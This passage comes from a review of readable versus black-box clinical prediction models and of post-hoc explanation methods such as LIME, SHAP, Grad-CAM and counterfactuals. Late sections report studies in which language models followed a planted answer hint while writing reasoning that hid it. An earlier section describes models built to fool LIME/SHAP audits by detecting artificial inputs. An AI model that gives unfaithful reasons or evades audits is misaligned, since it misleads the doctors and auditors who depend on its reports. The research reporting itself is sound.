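They observed the last step in 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain conditions. When they added noise to four real datasets, the best depth for a decision tree fell, as they had predicted.

### What the argument assumes

The argument depends on the outcome being noisy. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts that the argument may fail where the input fully determines the answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. She thinks this is why very complex neural networks dominate computer vision and language but have made little difference to noisy problems.

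The simple models also have to be flexible enough to approximate the complex ones. A linear model can't represent a risk that is high in infancy, low in middle age and high again in old age, but an additive model can. Rudin suspects Breiman saw a trade-off because his simple models were linear regressions and the trees built by CART, his 1984 method. CART chooses one split at a time without checking whether a different tree of the same size would be better. Computers can now make that check in seconds or minutes for many datasets.

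Even when these conditions hold, the theory shows only that a simple model probably exists. The guarantee depends on prediction errors across all future patients, which nobody can measure. Semenova and colleagues instead suggest an indirect check, which is to compare several standard methods on the same dataset. If the methods score about equally, the dataset's Rashomon set is probably large, and a readable model is worth searching for.

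In the theorems, a "simple" model is one that belongs to a smaller or smoother family of functions, and a doctor may still be unable to read it. The models in the set are also not interchangeable for the individual patient, because two models with the same error rate can be wrong about different people. A hospital that replaces a black box with an equally accurate points score will therefore change which patients it flags.

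### Logistic regression against machine learning

*A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues, 2019) covered 71 studies from 2016 and 2017 that had applied both logistic regression and machine learning to patient data. The reviewers judged 137 of the studies' 282 AUC comparisons to be at high risk of bias, for example because the two models used different variables, or because it was unclear whether researchers had kept the test patients separate during training. In these comparisons, machine learning was ahead by an average of 0.34 on the log-odds scale, enough to raise an AUC from 0.75 to 0.81. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the average difference was zero.

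The average difference of zero between machine learning and logistic regression has a margin of error. If logistic regression had an AUC of 0.75, the result would be compatible with an average AUC for machine learning from 0.71 to 0.78.

The review also doesn't quite compare readable models with unreadable ones. The most common "machine learning" method was the single decision tree, which people can often read, and trees did worse than the other methods. Logistic regression was at a disadvantage too, because only seven of the 71 studies checked whether any risk followed a curve instead of a straight line. Of the 26 studies with neural networks, 22 used a single hidden layer, so the review offers little evidence about today's much larger networks.

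### A fall-risk score against XGBoost

More recent work has compared readable models with stronger black-box models. Nurses in many hospitals use the Johns Hopkins Fall Risk Assessment Tool, a points score with 18 items, to decide which inpatients need extra protection. In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2025) used a computer to choose new points for the tool from data on about 34,000 admissions to three hospitals. They kept the cut-offs of 6 and 13 points and set rules for the new points, such as never giving a patient over 80 fewer points for age than one of 70. They compared the new score with XGBoost, a black-box model that adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the trees before it.

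The original score had an AUC of 0.86. With additional items from the hospital record, the new score reached 0.91 and XGBoost, the black-box model, reached 0.94. XGBoost had a larger lead, 0.92 against 0.85, on a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of flagged patients who are true cases.

However, these models predicted which patients would receive intensive preventive care rather than which would fall, because fewer than 1% of admissions included a fall. The team labelled patients high-risk if they had received at least six intensive preventive measures, such as a bed alarm or constant observation, in each three-day window for at least half of the stay. XGBoost was therefore better at predicting whom the staff would protect, which may not be the same as predicting who would fall.

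The published counts allow a rough check against actual falls. Of the 498 admissions with a fall, the original score placed 183 in its top category and the new score placed 249, an increase of 36%. Among the 53,709 admissions without a fall, the number in the top category rose 82%, from 7,115 to 12,922. These counts may make the new score look worse than it is, because preventive care may have kept some of those patients from falling. Past treatment also obscured the true risk of asthmatic patients with pneumonia.

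A fall in the six months before admission used to add five points to the score, but adds none in the new version. A nurse who sees this can ask whether it makes sense. All the tests used patients from the same three hospitals, so it's unknown whether either model would do as well elsewhere.

### Hospital admissions in UK primary care

In *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction*, Aslam, Chapman and colleagues (2026) trained three models on the general-practice records of 570,125 patients to predict which people aged 65 and over would have an emergency hospital admission within a year. The first was a logistic regression with LASSO, a penalty that sets many of the weights to zero. The second was a random forest, which averages the answers of 500 decision trees. The third was a neural network that also used the order and timing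 of each patient's medical events.

The team tested the models by cross-validation, using each fifth of the training patients in turn as the test group, and then on 63,347 patients they had set aside.

| Model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC in patients kept aside | Calibration slope | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.705 | 0.733 | 0.817 | 0.013 |
| Random forest | 0.734 | 0.710 | 0.759 | 0.009 |
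| Neural network | 0.712 | 0.702 | 0.391 | 0.008 |

Logistic regression ranked last in cross-validation but first in the final test, which was large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. The team had fitted logistic regression and the random forest for that test with extra weight on the rarer outcome, which may explain part of the reversal.

The calibration results also conflict. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower slope means that the predicted risks are too extreme. The neural network has by far the worst slope. But it also has the smallest average gap between predicted and observed rates, probably because most patients' predictions fall in a range where the errors are small. Aslam and colleagues rely on the slope when they recommend logistic regression for clinical use.

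The study's logistic regression kept 548 non-zero weights, too many for anyone to follow. The study is therefore good evidence that a model with a simple form can match a complex one on these records, but weaker evidence that a model small enough to read can do so.

### Common faults in the comparisons

Much of the remaining evidence comes from small studies, which tend to find no difference because they have too few patients to detect one. In *Predictors of Six-Month Functional Outcome After Chronic Subdural Hematoma Surgery*, a study of 78 patients with bleeding around the brain, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.881 and XGBoost 0.885. The researchers calculated that they could reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.031, and warned that their result does not prove the methods are equivalent.

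Testing a model on the patients used to build it favours the black box. In *Machine learning model for ACLF risk in decompensated cirrhosis*, a study of liver failure, a random forest scored 0.833 against 0.776 for logistic regression in the 252 training patients. In 108 other patients, the random forest scored 0.700 against 0.724, though either difference could be due to chance. Tests at a different hospital are stricter still, but rare. *Prediction models for post-induction hypotension in patients undergoing general anesthesia* reviewed 17 models that predict a fall in blood pressure after anaesthesia begins. Their AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.95 in the patients used to develop them. Researchers had tested only one at a different institution, where its AUC was 0.654.

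Some reviews do favour machine learning. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of risk prediction models for anastomotic leak*, on a complication of stomach cancer surgery, found an average AUC of 0.846 for machine learning and 0.775 for regression in externally validated models, but only two of the six studies used machine learning. *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction after percutaneous coronary intervention* found a marginal advantage for machine learning in patients who had had a blocked heart artery opened, but every study it included had a high risk of bias. For stroke treatment, *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy* reported similar average AUCs, 0.83 for regression and 0.81 for machine learning, but the machine-learning models ranged from 0.65 to 0.98.

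A comparison can mislead in either direction if one of the models is weak or untuned. *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming* (Wielinga and Heyninck, 2025) compared a rule-learning program with four other methods, mostly at default settings. On a kidney disease dataset, the rules were right 62% of the time and a neural network 95%. But 250 of the 400 patients had the disease, so predicting disease for everyone would also have scored about 62%. The result probably reflects a failure of that rule learner more than a limit on what rules can do. On heart disease the scores were 74% and 81%, a gap that is harder to dismiss.

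In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin proposed requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Sellers would then have to build a readable model, and critics could check whether they had built it carefully.

### Foundation models for tables

Since the 2019 review, developers have produced a new kind of black box for tables of patient data. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network trained in advance on many other tables. TabPFN, a widely used example, was trained mostly on artificial ones. A hospital gives the network its past patients' measurements and outcomes along with a new patient's measurements, and the network returns a probability without further training. This process produces no formula for the hospital's patients that a doctor could read, and each prediction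 depends on all the past patients in the table as well as on the network's weights.

*A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (Lotfian Delouee, In 't Veld and Schut, 2026) reports that the second version of TabPFN outperformed all earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows, and that the third can handle a million rows. *TabPFN-3* (2026) lists medical uses that include predicting the outcome of tuberculosis treatment and the concentration of an antibiotic in the blood. The results on small datasets matter for this debate because logistic regression has usually been competitive there. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a random forest needed more than 20 times as many cases per variable as logistic regression to perform stably. A network that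 has already learned from other tables, as TabPFN has, may need far fewer cases.

Whether the probabilities are reliable is less clear. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) found an average calibration error of 3 to 4 percentage points for TabPFN and about 6 for logistic regression, but the data were not ordinary clinical tables. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) reached the conclusion in its title using simulated patients, whose true risks are known, whereas data on real patients show only who fell ill. The paper also cites work in which established machine-learning methods matched the foundation models on clinical predictions. The Rashomon argument suggests that gains would be small on noisy outcomes, since no amount of prior training can predict chance. A hospital could measure the gain by comparing TabPFN with a well-tuned additive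 model on its own past patients.

### Images, waveforms and free text

Black-box models clearly predict better than readable ones when the input is an image, a waveform such as an EEG, or a doctor's written notes. Hu and colleagues, who find no best method for clinical tables, accept that machine learning is clearly superior for images and text. The size of the advantage is hard to state as one number, because a points score can't use an X-ray until a person or a network has turned it into named findings, and Christodoulou and colleagues excluded studies that made predictions from individual images or signals.

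Complex models seem to be needed mainly to turn material such as images and text into numbers. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another network has computed from such material. With the longest lists, logistic regression, which is a simple formula, was right 87.2% of the time and TabPFN 85.8%. But the numbers in an embedding have no labels, so a doctor could not have read that formula either.

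People can pick out the features from raw data themselves, as neurologists do when they read an EEG for the 2HELPS2B seizure score, but this takes an expert's time, and the score misses any useful signal that is not among its items. Similarly, a score can use only the facts that someone has extracted from clinical notes. Prototype and concept bottleneck networks are a compromise, and Rudin argues that image models can gain some readability of this kind without losing accuracy.

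The difference in accuracy between readable models and networks depends on the type of outcome as well as the type of input. An X-ray contains most of the information needed to detect a broken bone, and a network can use very fine detail in the image. But whether a patient with pneumonia will die within 30 days depends on much that no X-ray shows, and CAPE did not outperform the Pneumonia Severity Index at predicting it. A hospital that insists on a readable model should therefore expect to lose more accuracy when detecting what is in an image than when predicting what will happen to the patient.

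### From a gap in accuracy to patients

A difference of 0.03 in AUC doesn't reveal how many patients are worse off. Net benefit, the quantity used in decision curve analysis, comes closer:

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

TP is the number of true cases that the model flags, FP the number of false alarms, *n* the number of patients and *p* the decision threshold. The factor *p*/(1 − *p*) is the harm-to-benefit ratio from the ADNEX example. At a threshold of 20% it is 0.25, so four false alarms cancel out the benefit of flagging one true case.

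The table compares two invented models, a black box and a readable score, on 1,000 inpatients, 100 of whom have the early stages of a dangerous infection. Staff treat everyone with a predicted risk of 20% or more. The last two rows show how the comparison changes if the readable score is weaker or the black box is badly calibrated.

| Model | True cases flagged | False alarms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
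| Black box | 80 | 180 | 0.080 − 0.045 = 0.035 |
| Readable score | 80 | 184 | 0.080 − 0.046 = 0.034 |
| Weaker readable score | 68 | 180 | 0.068 − 0.045 = 0.023 |
| Black box with every risk halved | 40 | 40 | 0.040 − 0.010 = 0.030 |

Treating nobody has a net benefit of 0, and treating everybody has one of −0.125, so all four are worth using.

The readable score identifies the same 80 patients as the black box and leads to four more unnecessary treatments. Its AUC could still be 0.03 lower if it is worse at ranking patients whose risks are all well under 20%. Mistaking a 3% risk for an 8% risk lowers the AUC but changes nobody's treatment, so the hospital would lose almost nothing by choosing the readable score.

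The weaker readable score could also have an AUC 0.03 below the black box's, but make its mistakes close to the threshold and miss 12 more infections per 1,000 patients. If early treatment saves one in four of the patients it reaches, those missed infections would lead to three additional deaths, or 60 a year in a hospital with 20,000 such patients. They would cause no additional deaths if early treatment made no difference to survival.

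Halving every predicted risk leaves the black box's AUC unchanged, but staff now treat only patients whose predicted risk was originally 40% or more. The black box's net benefit falls below that of the readable score, yet it would still rank first in a study that reported only AUC. Recalibration can correct this, as it did for CAPE, if someone has checked the predictions against outcomes.

The badly calibrated black box also misses 40 more infections than the original, yet its net benefit is only 0.005 lower because it causes 140 fewer false alarms. This trade is reasonable only if needless treatment is quite harmful. If the treatment is a cheap and safe antibiotic, 20% is too high a threshold, and the hospital should compare the models again at a lower one, such as 5%, where a missed infection counts as much as 19 false alarms.

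## Explanations added to a black box

A hospital that uses a black-box model because it predicts better may still want to know why it gave a patient a particular risk estimate. Post-hoc explanation methods try to explain the estimate by running a second procedure on the finished model. Many of them need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work on secret models as well as complex ones. The difficulty is faithfulness, the degree to which the explanation matches what the model computed. A doctor cannot check this by reading the model, because it is either secret or too complex to understand.

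### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", builds a small readable model that imitates the black box for patients who closely resemble the one in question. It works as follows:

1. The software makes thousands of altered copies of the patient's record, for example with a slightly higher age or a slightly lower blood pressure.
2. The black box gives a risk for each copy.
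3. The software gives more weight to the copies that are most like the real patient.
4. It fits a simple weighted sum of the measurements to the black box's risks. The weights in that sum are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + Ω(*g*). Here *f* is the black box, *π* measures how close each altered copy is to the patient, *L* measures the mismatch between *f* and *g*, giving more weight to close copies, and Ω penalises complexity in *g*. For an image, the software makes the copies by blacking out patches instead of changing measurements. *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology* (Costa da Silva, 2026) used 10,000 altered copies of each microscope image.

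The weight a local explanation gives to a variable depends on which cases count as "close" to the patient. Suppose a black box's predicted risk rises steeply with urea up to 10 mmol/litre and is flat after that. For a patient at 9.5, urea gets a large weight if the neighbourhood is narrow and a smaller one if it is wide. Both weights describe the black box fairly over the range they cover, but the doctor sees only one of them, usually without the range.

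### SHAP, with two measurements

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. Here the players are the patient's measurements, and the payout is the difference between this patient's risk and the average risk. Padmanabhan and colleagues note that many people regard SHAP as the "gold standard" for explaining individual predictions.

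Take an invented sepsis model that uses only age and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen. For one patient it gives these risks:

| Measurements available | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Age alone | 20% |
| Lactate alone | 30% |
| Both | 60% |

There are 50 percentage points to divide. If age comes first, it adds 10 points and lactate adds the other 40. If lactate comes first, it adds 20 and age adds 30. SHAP averages the two orders, so age receives (10 + 30)/2 = 20 points and lactate receives (40 + 20)/2 = 30. The general formula for measurement *i* out of *n* is

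*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of measurements that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the predicted risk when only the measurements in *S* are available. Twenty measurements have more than a million possible sets, so general-purpose versions of SHAP usually evaluate only a sample of them.

Most models can't run with a measurement missing, so SHAP software fills each gap with values from other patients and averages the results. The usual version ignores links between measurements, so it may run the black box on unrealistic patients, such as a pregnant woman of 85. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) cites work showing that SHAP values become inaccurate when measurements are related, as most medical measurements are.

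The two SHAP values also cannot show how the measurements interact. In the table, 20 of the 50 points appear only when both measurements are available. A different model might give 30% for age alone, 40% for lactate alone and the same 60% for both, with no interaction. SHAP would again report 20 points for age and 30 for lactate. But if the doctor suspects a laboratory error and sets the lactate result aside, the predicted risk falls to 20% in the first model and 30% in the second.

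### Saliency maps

A saliency map is a heat map, like the coloured overlay that CAPE adds to an X-ray. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Grad-CAM, a very common method in medical imaging, works from the network's last image-processing layer instead. That layer contains a stack of coarse grids, each of which responds to a different pattern in the image. The software takes three steps:

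1. It calculates how strongly the score for the diagnosis depends on each grid, and averages this over the grid to get one weight.
2. It multiplies each grid by its weight and adds the grids together.
3. It sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result to the size of the image.

Suppose two grids have weights of 0.8 and −0.5. At a spot where their values are 5 and 2, the weighted total is 3.0 and the map is bright. Where the values are 1 and 4, the total is −1.2 and the map is blank. The stretching in step 3 blurs the coloured areas. Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM are variants that calculate separate weights for different positions in a grid.

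### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is an altered version of a patient's data that would have changed the model's output. For example, a sepsis alert might not have gone off if the patient's lactate had been 2.1 mmol/litre instead of 4.0. A program searches for the smallest alteration that changes the output.

Anyone who can run the model can enter the altered values and confirm the result, so a correctly computed counterfactual is always true of the model. But each counterfactual describes only one way to change the result. Another might leave the lactate alone and lower the breathing rate, and the program may display only one of them. A third might make the patient 20 years younger, which has no practical use. None of them shows that treating the patient's lactate would reduce the danger, because the model has learned which measurements are associated with sepsis, not what causes it.

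### Two arguments against post-hoc explanation

Rudin (2018) argued in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* that an explanation can't match a black box completely. If it did, it would be equivalent to the black box, and the hospital could use it instead. Every explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. If a simple model agrees with the black box for 90% of patients, it misdescribes the black box's output for the other 10%, and a doctor doesn't know which group the current patient is in.

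A simple model can closely match a black box's predictions without showing how the black box makes them. Rudin's example comes from criminal justice, where models predict whether someone will be arrested again, mostly from age and criminal record. Both are correlated with race in the data she discusses, so a simple model based on race could reproduce many of the predictions. But explaining them by race would be false if the original model never used it. In medicine, a simple model based on age might similarly imitate a black box that uses kidney function. Rudin proposes calling such accounts "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

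Rudin's argument is strongest against a simple model meant to stand in for the whole black box, and weaker against methods that are meant to explain less. A counterfactual correctly gives the black box's output for one altered patient, and a fully calculated SHAP value is also correct, though the question it answers is rather odd. Both leave out most of the calculation but don't misdescribe it. Rudin's separate objection that an explanation can be correct but too incomplete to make sense does apply to these methods. A saliency map, for instance, marks the region that mattered without showing what the network did with it.

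In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam made a related argument about medicine. According to the summary in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), explanation methods can help people understand how a model behaves in general but cannot justify its output for one patient. Users often can't tell whether an individual explanation is sensible, so they fall back on intuition.

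When a network classes a patient as having pneumonia, a heat map might colour the lower left lung. The radiologist sees a shadow there and assumes that the network used it. But the network may have responded to the edge of the heart, a tube or the grain of the image, and the map would look the same, so the radiologist has supplied the reason. On this view, the hope placed in such maps is false because they reassure the radiologist without adding any grounds for trusting the diagnosis.

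Cinà and colleagues accept this for images but think it applies less to health records. They argue that a pixel means nothing by itself, whereas body mass index and glucose have plain meanings. A clinician who sees that these two drove a prediction can therefore judge whether that is reasonable. This is a fair point, but the sepsis example shows that a doctor can know exactly what "lactate, 30 points" refers to and still not know how the model used it.

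### Scrambling the weights

Researchers have also tested explanations directly. In a well-known early test, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a saliency map that reflects the model should change a great deal.

Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed after the scrambling. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model. Maps from plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM did change. Maps from two other methods still looked right to the eye, but their positive and negative values no longer matched the originals. A second test used networks trained on randomly shuffled labels, and Guided Backpropagation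 still marked plausible parts of the image.

These experiments used photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the results depend on the task. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation marked the correct object and passed. It may therefore have failed earlier partly because the pictures had only one thing to outline. Passing shows only that a map depends on the model's weights, not that it marks the right places.

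### Heat maps against radiologists' outlines

Another way to test a heat map is to compare it with an outline drawn by an expert. Saporta, Gui and colleagues did this in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022) for seven methods and ten findings, such as fluid around the lung. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and a separate group drew a second set to show how well people agree. The main score was intersection over union (IoU), the area that two outlines share divided by the total area they cover. It is 0 for no overlap and 1 for a perfect match.

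Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its average IoU was 27% worse than the radiologists'. For lung lesions, which are often small, it was 76% worse. The network detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices very well, with an AUC of 0.97, but the map's brightest point fell on the device only 36% of the time. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, the maps outperformed the radiologists.

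Recent results vary just as widely. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to its core. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reported an average overlap (IoU) of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines on 912 images, and the brightest point was inside the lesion 91% of the time. The studies used different scans and networks, so a good result for one system is weak evidence that another will do well.

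A map can agree with a radiologist without faithfully showing what the network relied on. If a network relies on a label printed in the corner of an X-ray, a faithful map will mark the corner and match the radiologist's markings poorly, while a map that always marks the lungs will match them well. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the network or the map was responsible for a poor match.

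Tests of faithfulness therefore don't rely on experts. The software hides the pixels that the map ranks highest, a few at a time, and records how far the model's probability falls. If the map is faithful, the probability should drop quickly. Costa da Silva ran both kinds of test on networks that look for breast cancer cells in lymph nodes. On the best of three networks, Grad-CAM++ matched pathologists' outlines most closely, with an average IoU of 0.52 against 0.46 for SHAP. But SHAP scored highest for faithfulness, with the probability falling by an average of 0.61 as pixels were hidden.

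Costa da Silva recommends Grad-CAM++ for busy clinics and SHAP for research that needs the most faithful maps. A doctor who wants to know when to distrust the model seems to need the opposite, because this advice would give clinics the most convincing maps rather than the most faithful ones. The masking test can also mislead, because a partly hidden image is unlike anything in the training data and the model's output may change for that reason. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 review of 124 imaging studies, recommends such tests but reports that standard ways of evaluating explanations are still scarce.

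Both Saporta and colleagues and Costa da Silva scored maps only for images in which the network had correctly detected the finding. This sensibly avoids counting the network's mistakes against the map. But the scores therefore provide little evidence about the explanations doctors would see when the network is wrong, when they would most need a good one.

### Different methods, different reasons

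Two methods can also give different reasons for the same prediction. In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five measurements, depending on the model and the stage of disease. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* (2026) compared SHAP, LIME and a method that shuffles one measurement at a time to see how much accuracy drops. The highest correlation between any two of their rankings was 0.11, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means no relation.

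*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) replies that this kind of disagreement between methods is mostly unsurprising, because they calculate different things. In the sepsis model, lactate adds 20 points if it is the only measurement and 40 if age is already available, and SHAP averages these to 30. All three figures are correct. On this view, a method is unstable only if it gives different answers when every setting is the same.

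That defends the methods but doesn't help the doctor, who sees "lactate, 30 points" on a screen and has no reason to suspect that other settings would have produced 20 or 40. LIME also has some instability in the stricter sense, with results that vary from one run to the next, because it relies on randomly altered copies of the patient's data. Patel found it 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than SHAP, though the test used census data on incomes, not medical records.

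SHAP was sensitive to how ages were grouped. Patel grouped people's ages into three, five or ten bands before feeding them to an unchanged model. Depending on the bands, between 45% and 94% of people had a large change in the SHAP value for age although their predicted class stayed the same. Part of this change is legitimate because the model received slightly different ages, and the features' order of importance barely changed. Still, hospital software often groups ages for reasons unrelated to explanation, and a doctor would not know that the grouping had affected the SHAP values.

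The choice of heat-map method can reverse a comparison between models. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, trained three networks to classify chest X-rays, all with an AUC above 0.99, and measured how much their heat maps changed during further training. They used 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly before and after. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 had the most stable maps, with an overlap (IoU) of 0.78 between the earlier and later versions, against 0.70 for DenseNet201. With Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 led by 0.69 to 0.64. A company that wanted to advertise stable explanations could report whichever method favored its network.

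Explanations can differ because two models use the data differently, even when they make the same prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made the same prediction for the same case, using 20 general datasets. In 77% of the pairs, SHAP's three most important features were not the same for both models. SHAP gave identical values when repeated, so the difference must have come from the models. This is the Rashomon effect again. If several equally accurate models exist, the explanation a patient hears depends partly on which one the hospital bought.

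### What explanations do for developers

The best defence of these methods is that they help people build and test models. Cinà and colleagues argue that developers can use explanations to discard a medically implausible model before it reaches a clinical trial, and to decide which patient characteristics to balance between the trial's groups. They don't claim that the methods always work, and they advise using a simple white-box model whenever possible. But they argue that every technology fails in some circumstances, and that researchers still use significance tests even though many people misread them.

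A developer is much better placed than a doctor to use an unreliable explanation. Suppose the team that worried about asthma in the 1990s had been able to run SHAP on its neural network for thousands of pneumonia patients. If SHAP had shown asthma lowering the predicted risk for nearly all the asthmatic patients, the team would have had a reason to investigate. It could have changed the asthma entry in some records to see how the predictions changed, and asked doctors about the pattern. If the explanation had turned out to be misleading, the team would have lost an afternoon. A doctor with one patient and one explanation has neither the other cases nor the time for these checks.

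The critics largely agree that explanations are useful for checking models. In a 2020 talk reported in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi said that explanations should be used to audit models and find their flaws, but warned that they could make doctors trust bad advice. Rudin thinks an explanation method would have revealed that one network was relying on the word "portable" printed on X-rays.

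Audits that use LIME and SHAP explanations are less secure if the developer has something to hide. Patel cites Slack and colleagues, who showed that a biased model can be built so that these explanations look harmless. Both methods test the model on artificial patients, which are often odd enough for software to distinguish from real ones. The model can then use a harmless formula for the artificial patients and the biased one for real patients. As a remedy, Cinà and colleagues mention keeping such unrealistic patients out of the SHAP calculation. Outside auditors also need to run their own tests instead of relying on the seller's explanations.

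### Reasons written by language models

A language model can write out its reasons in plain English, often called its chain of thought. It writes one word or fragment at a time, and each depends on all the text before it. Reasons written before the answer are therefore part of the input that produces it, and they may be how the model actually reaches it. But the network's internal calculations may also favour one answer before it has written anything, in which case the reasons are a justification made up after the fact.

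To test whether a model's written reasons reflect how it reached its answer, researchers add something to the question that changes the answer and check whether the reasons mention it. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models that were current in 2025 (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5) on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered the questions with and without a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B."

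| Model | Chose the wrong option when the hint named it | Fall in accuracy | Mentioned the wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 65 points | almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 69 points | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 85% | 74 points | almost never |

The explanations from ChatGPT and Gemini gave a medical argument for the wrong answer, with almost no sign that an added one-line hint had decided it. Claude's explanations were more open about the hint, but Claude followed it about as often as the other models. Afolabi and colleagues also describe MedOmni-45°, an earlier benchmark with seven kinds of hint, on which no model combined good performance with safe handling of the hints.

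The hint was an extreme case because it stated the correct answer outright, and a model might reasonably treat that as information from the user. A real patient's notes would contain subtler cues, such as a previous doctor's mistaken diagnosis. The researchers detected mentions of the hint by searching for set phrases, so they may have missed some indirect ones. Neither point explains why two of the models so rarely mentioned the hint when it changed most of their answers.

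The same team asked each model to quote the words in the question that supported each step of its reasoning. They then deleted one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of these deletions changed the answer, which the team interprets as a sign that the models did not rely on many of their stated steps. This evidence is weaker because exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model could rely on one clue and still reach the same answer from the others when that clue is deleted.

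Results from older models do not always hold for newer ones. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes early experiments where models picked up a pattern in the position of the correct answers and never mentioned it in their reasoning. Afolabi and colleagues tested a similar pattern, making option B correct in every worked example, and found that it had almost no effect on the 2025 models. *Lie to Me* also describes a study in which three models trained to reason at length were substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, although the study used only one type of hint.

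*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) challenges the hint tests, arguing from experiments with small models and non-medical questions that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A model might be influenced by the hint and still rely on the medical steps it wrote down. This is a reasonable point about whether the written reasoning contributed to the answer, but it is little help to a doctor, who needs to know that the answer would have been different without the hint.

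A detail about the patient could have the same hidden effect. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* (2025) describes a hypothetical model whose explanations are clinically appropriate in every case, but whose recommendations across many patients vary with insurance status or zip code. To check for this, a hospital could take 1,000 case descriptions and make two copies of each that differ only in whether the patient is insured. Suppose the model recommended a scan for 620 of the insured patients and 550 of the uninsured ones. Each of the 2,000 explanations might still cite only sound medical reasons. The hospital would find the problem by comparing the recommendations, but could miss it if it only read the explanations.

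### When the task forces the model to write

*The AI Black Box* also suggests why some written reasoning may be more trustworthy than the rest. A language model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it produces each word, so if a problem needs more steps, it has to write down intermediate results and use them later. The hospital's article calls this "necessity-based transparency". For an easier task, such as recognising an obvious abnormality on an X-ray, the model can reach the answer without writing anything, and any explanation it gives is only a habit learned in training.

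Some drug doses depend on the patient's kidney function, which is calculated from age, weight and a blood test. If a model needs to write out the kidney figure before it can work out the dose, the written figure is part of its real calculation. Someone can check this by changing the figure and seeing whether the dose changes too. *Lie to Me* describes experiments of this type, which inserted mistakes into a model's reasoning or cut it short. But following a hint requires no working, so the accompanying text can be about anything. This may be why the hint tests produced such poor results.

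If the argument is right, the readable reasoning could disappear as models improve. A stronger model can do more steps before it needs to write, so it may not have to write out its reasoning on problems where today's model must. Developers may also build models that pass intermediate results along as lists of numbers instead of words, or shorten the reasoning to save time. *The AI Black Box* presents this as an argument and reports no experiment. The mechanism is plausible, though, so a hospital that relies on a model's written reasoning should test that reasoning again after every update.

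### Features inside the network

Other researchers try to interpret the network's internal numbers directly. Each layer represents an image as a long list of numbers, and a single number usually helps represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network trained to rewrite that list in terms of a large set of "features", only a few of which are active for any one image, and to rebuild the original list from them. Researchers then look at the images that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature accordingly, such as "fluid at the base of the lung".

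*MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and their written reports. The resulting features were easier to interpret than MedCLIP's original numbers, and each was more likely to correspond to a single concept. The team used another AI model, MedGemma, to name the features automatically.

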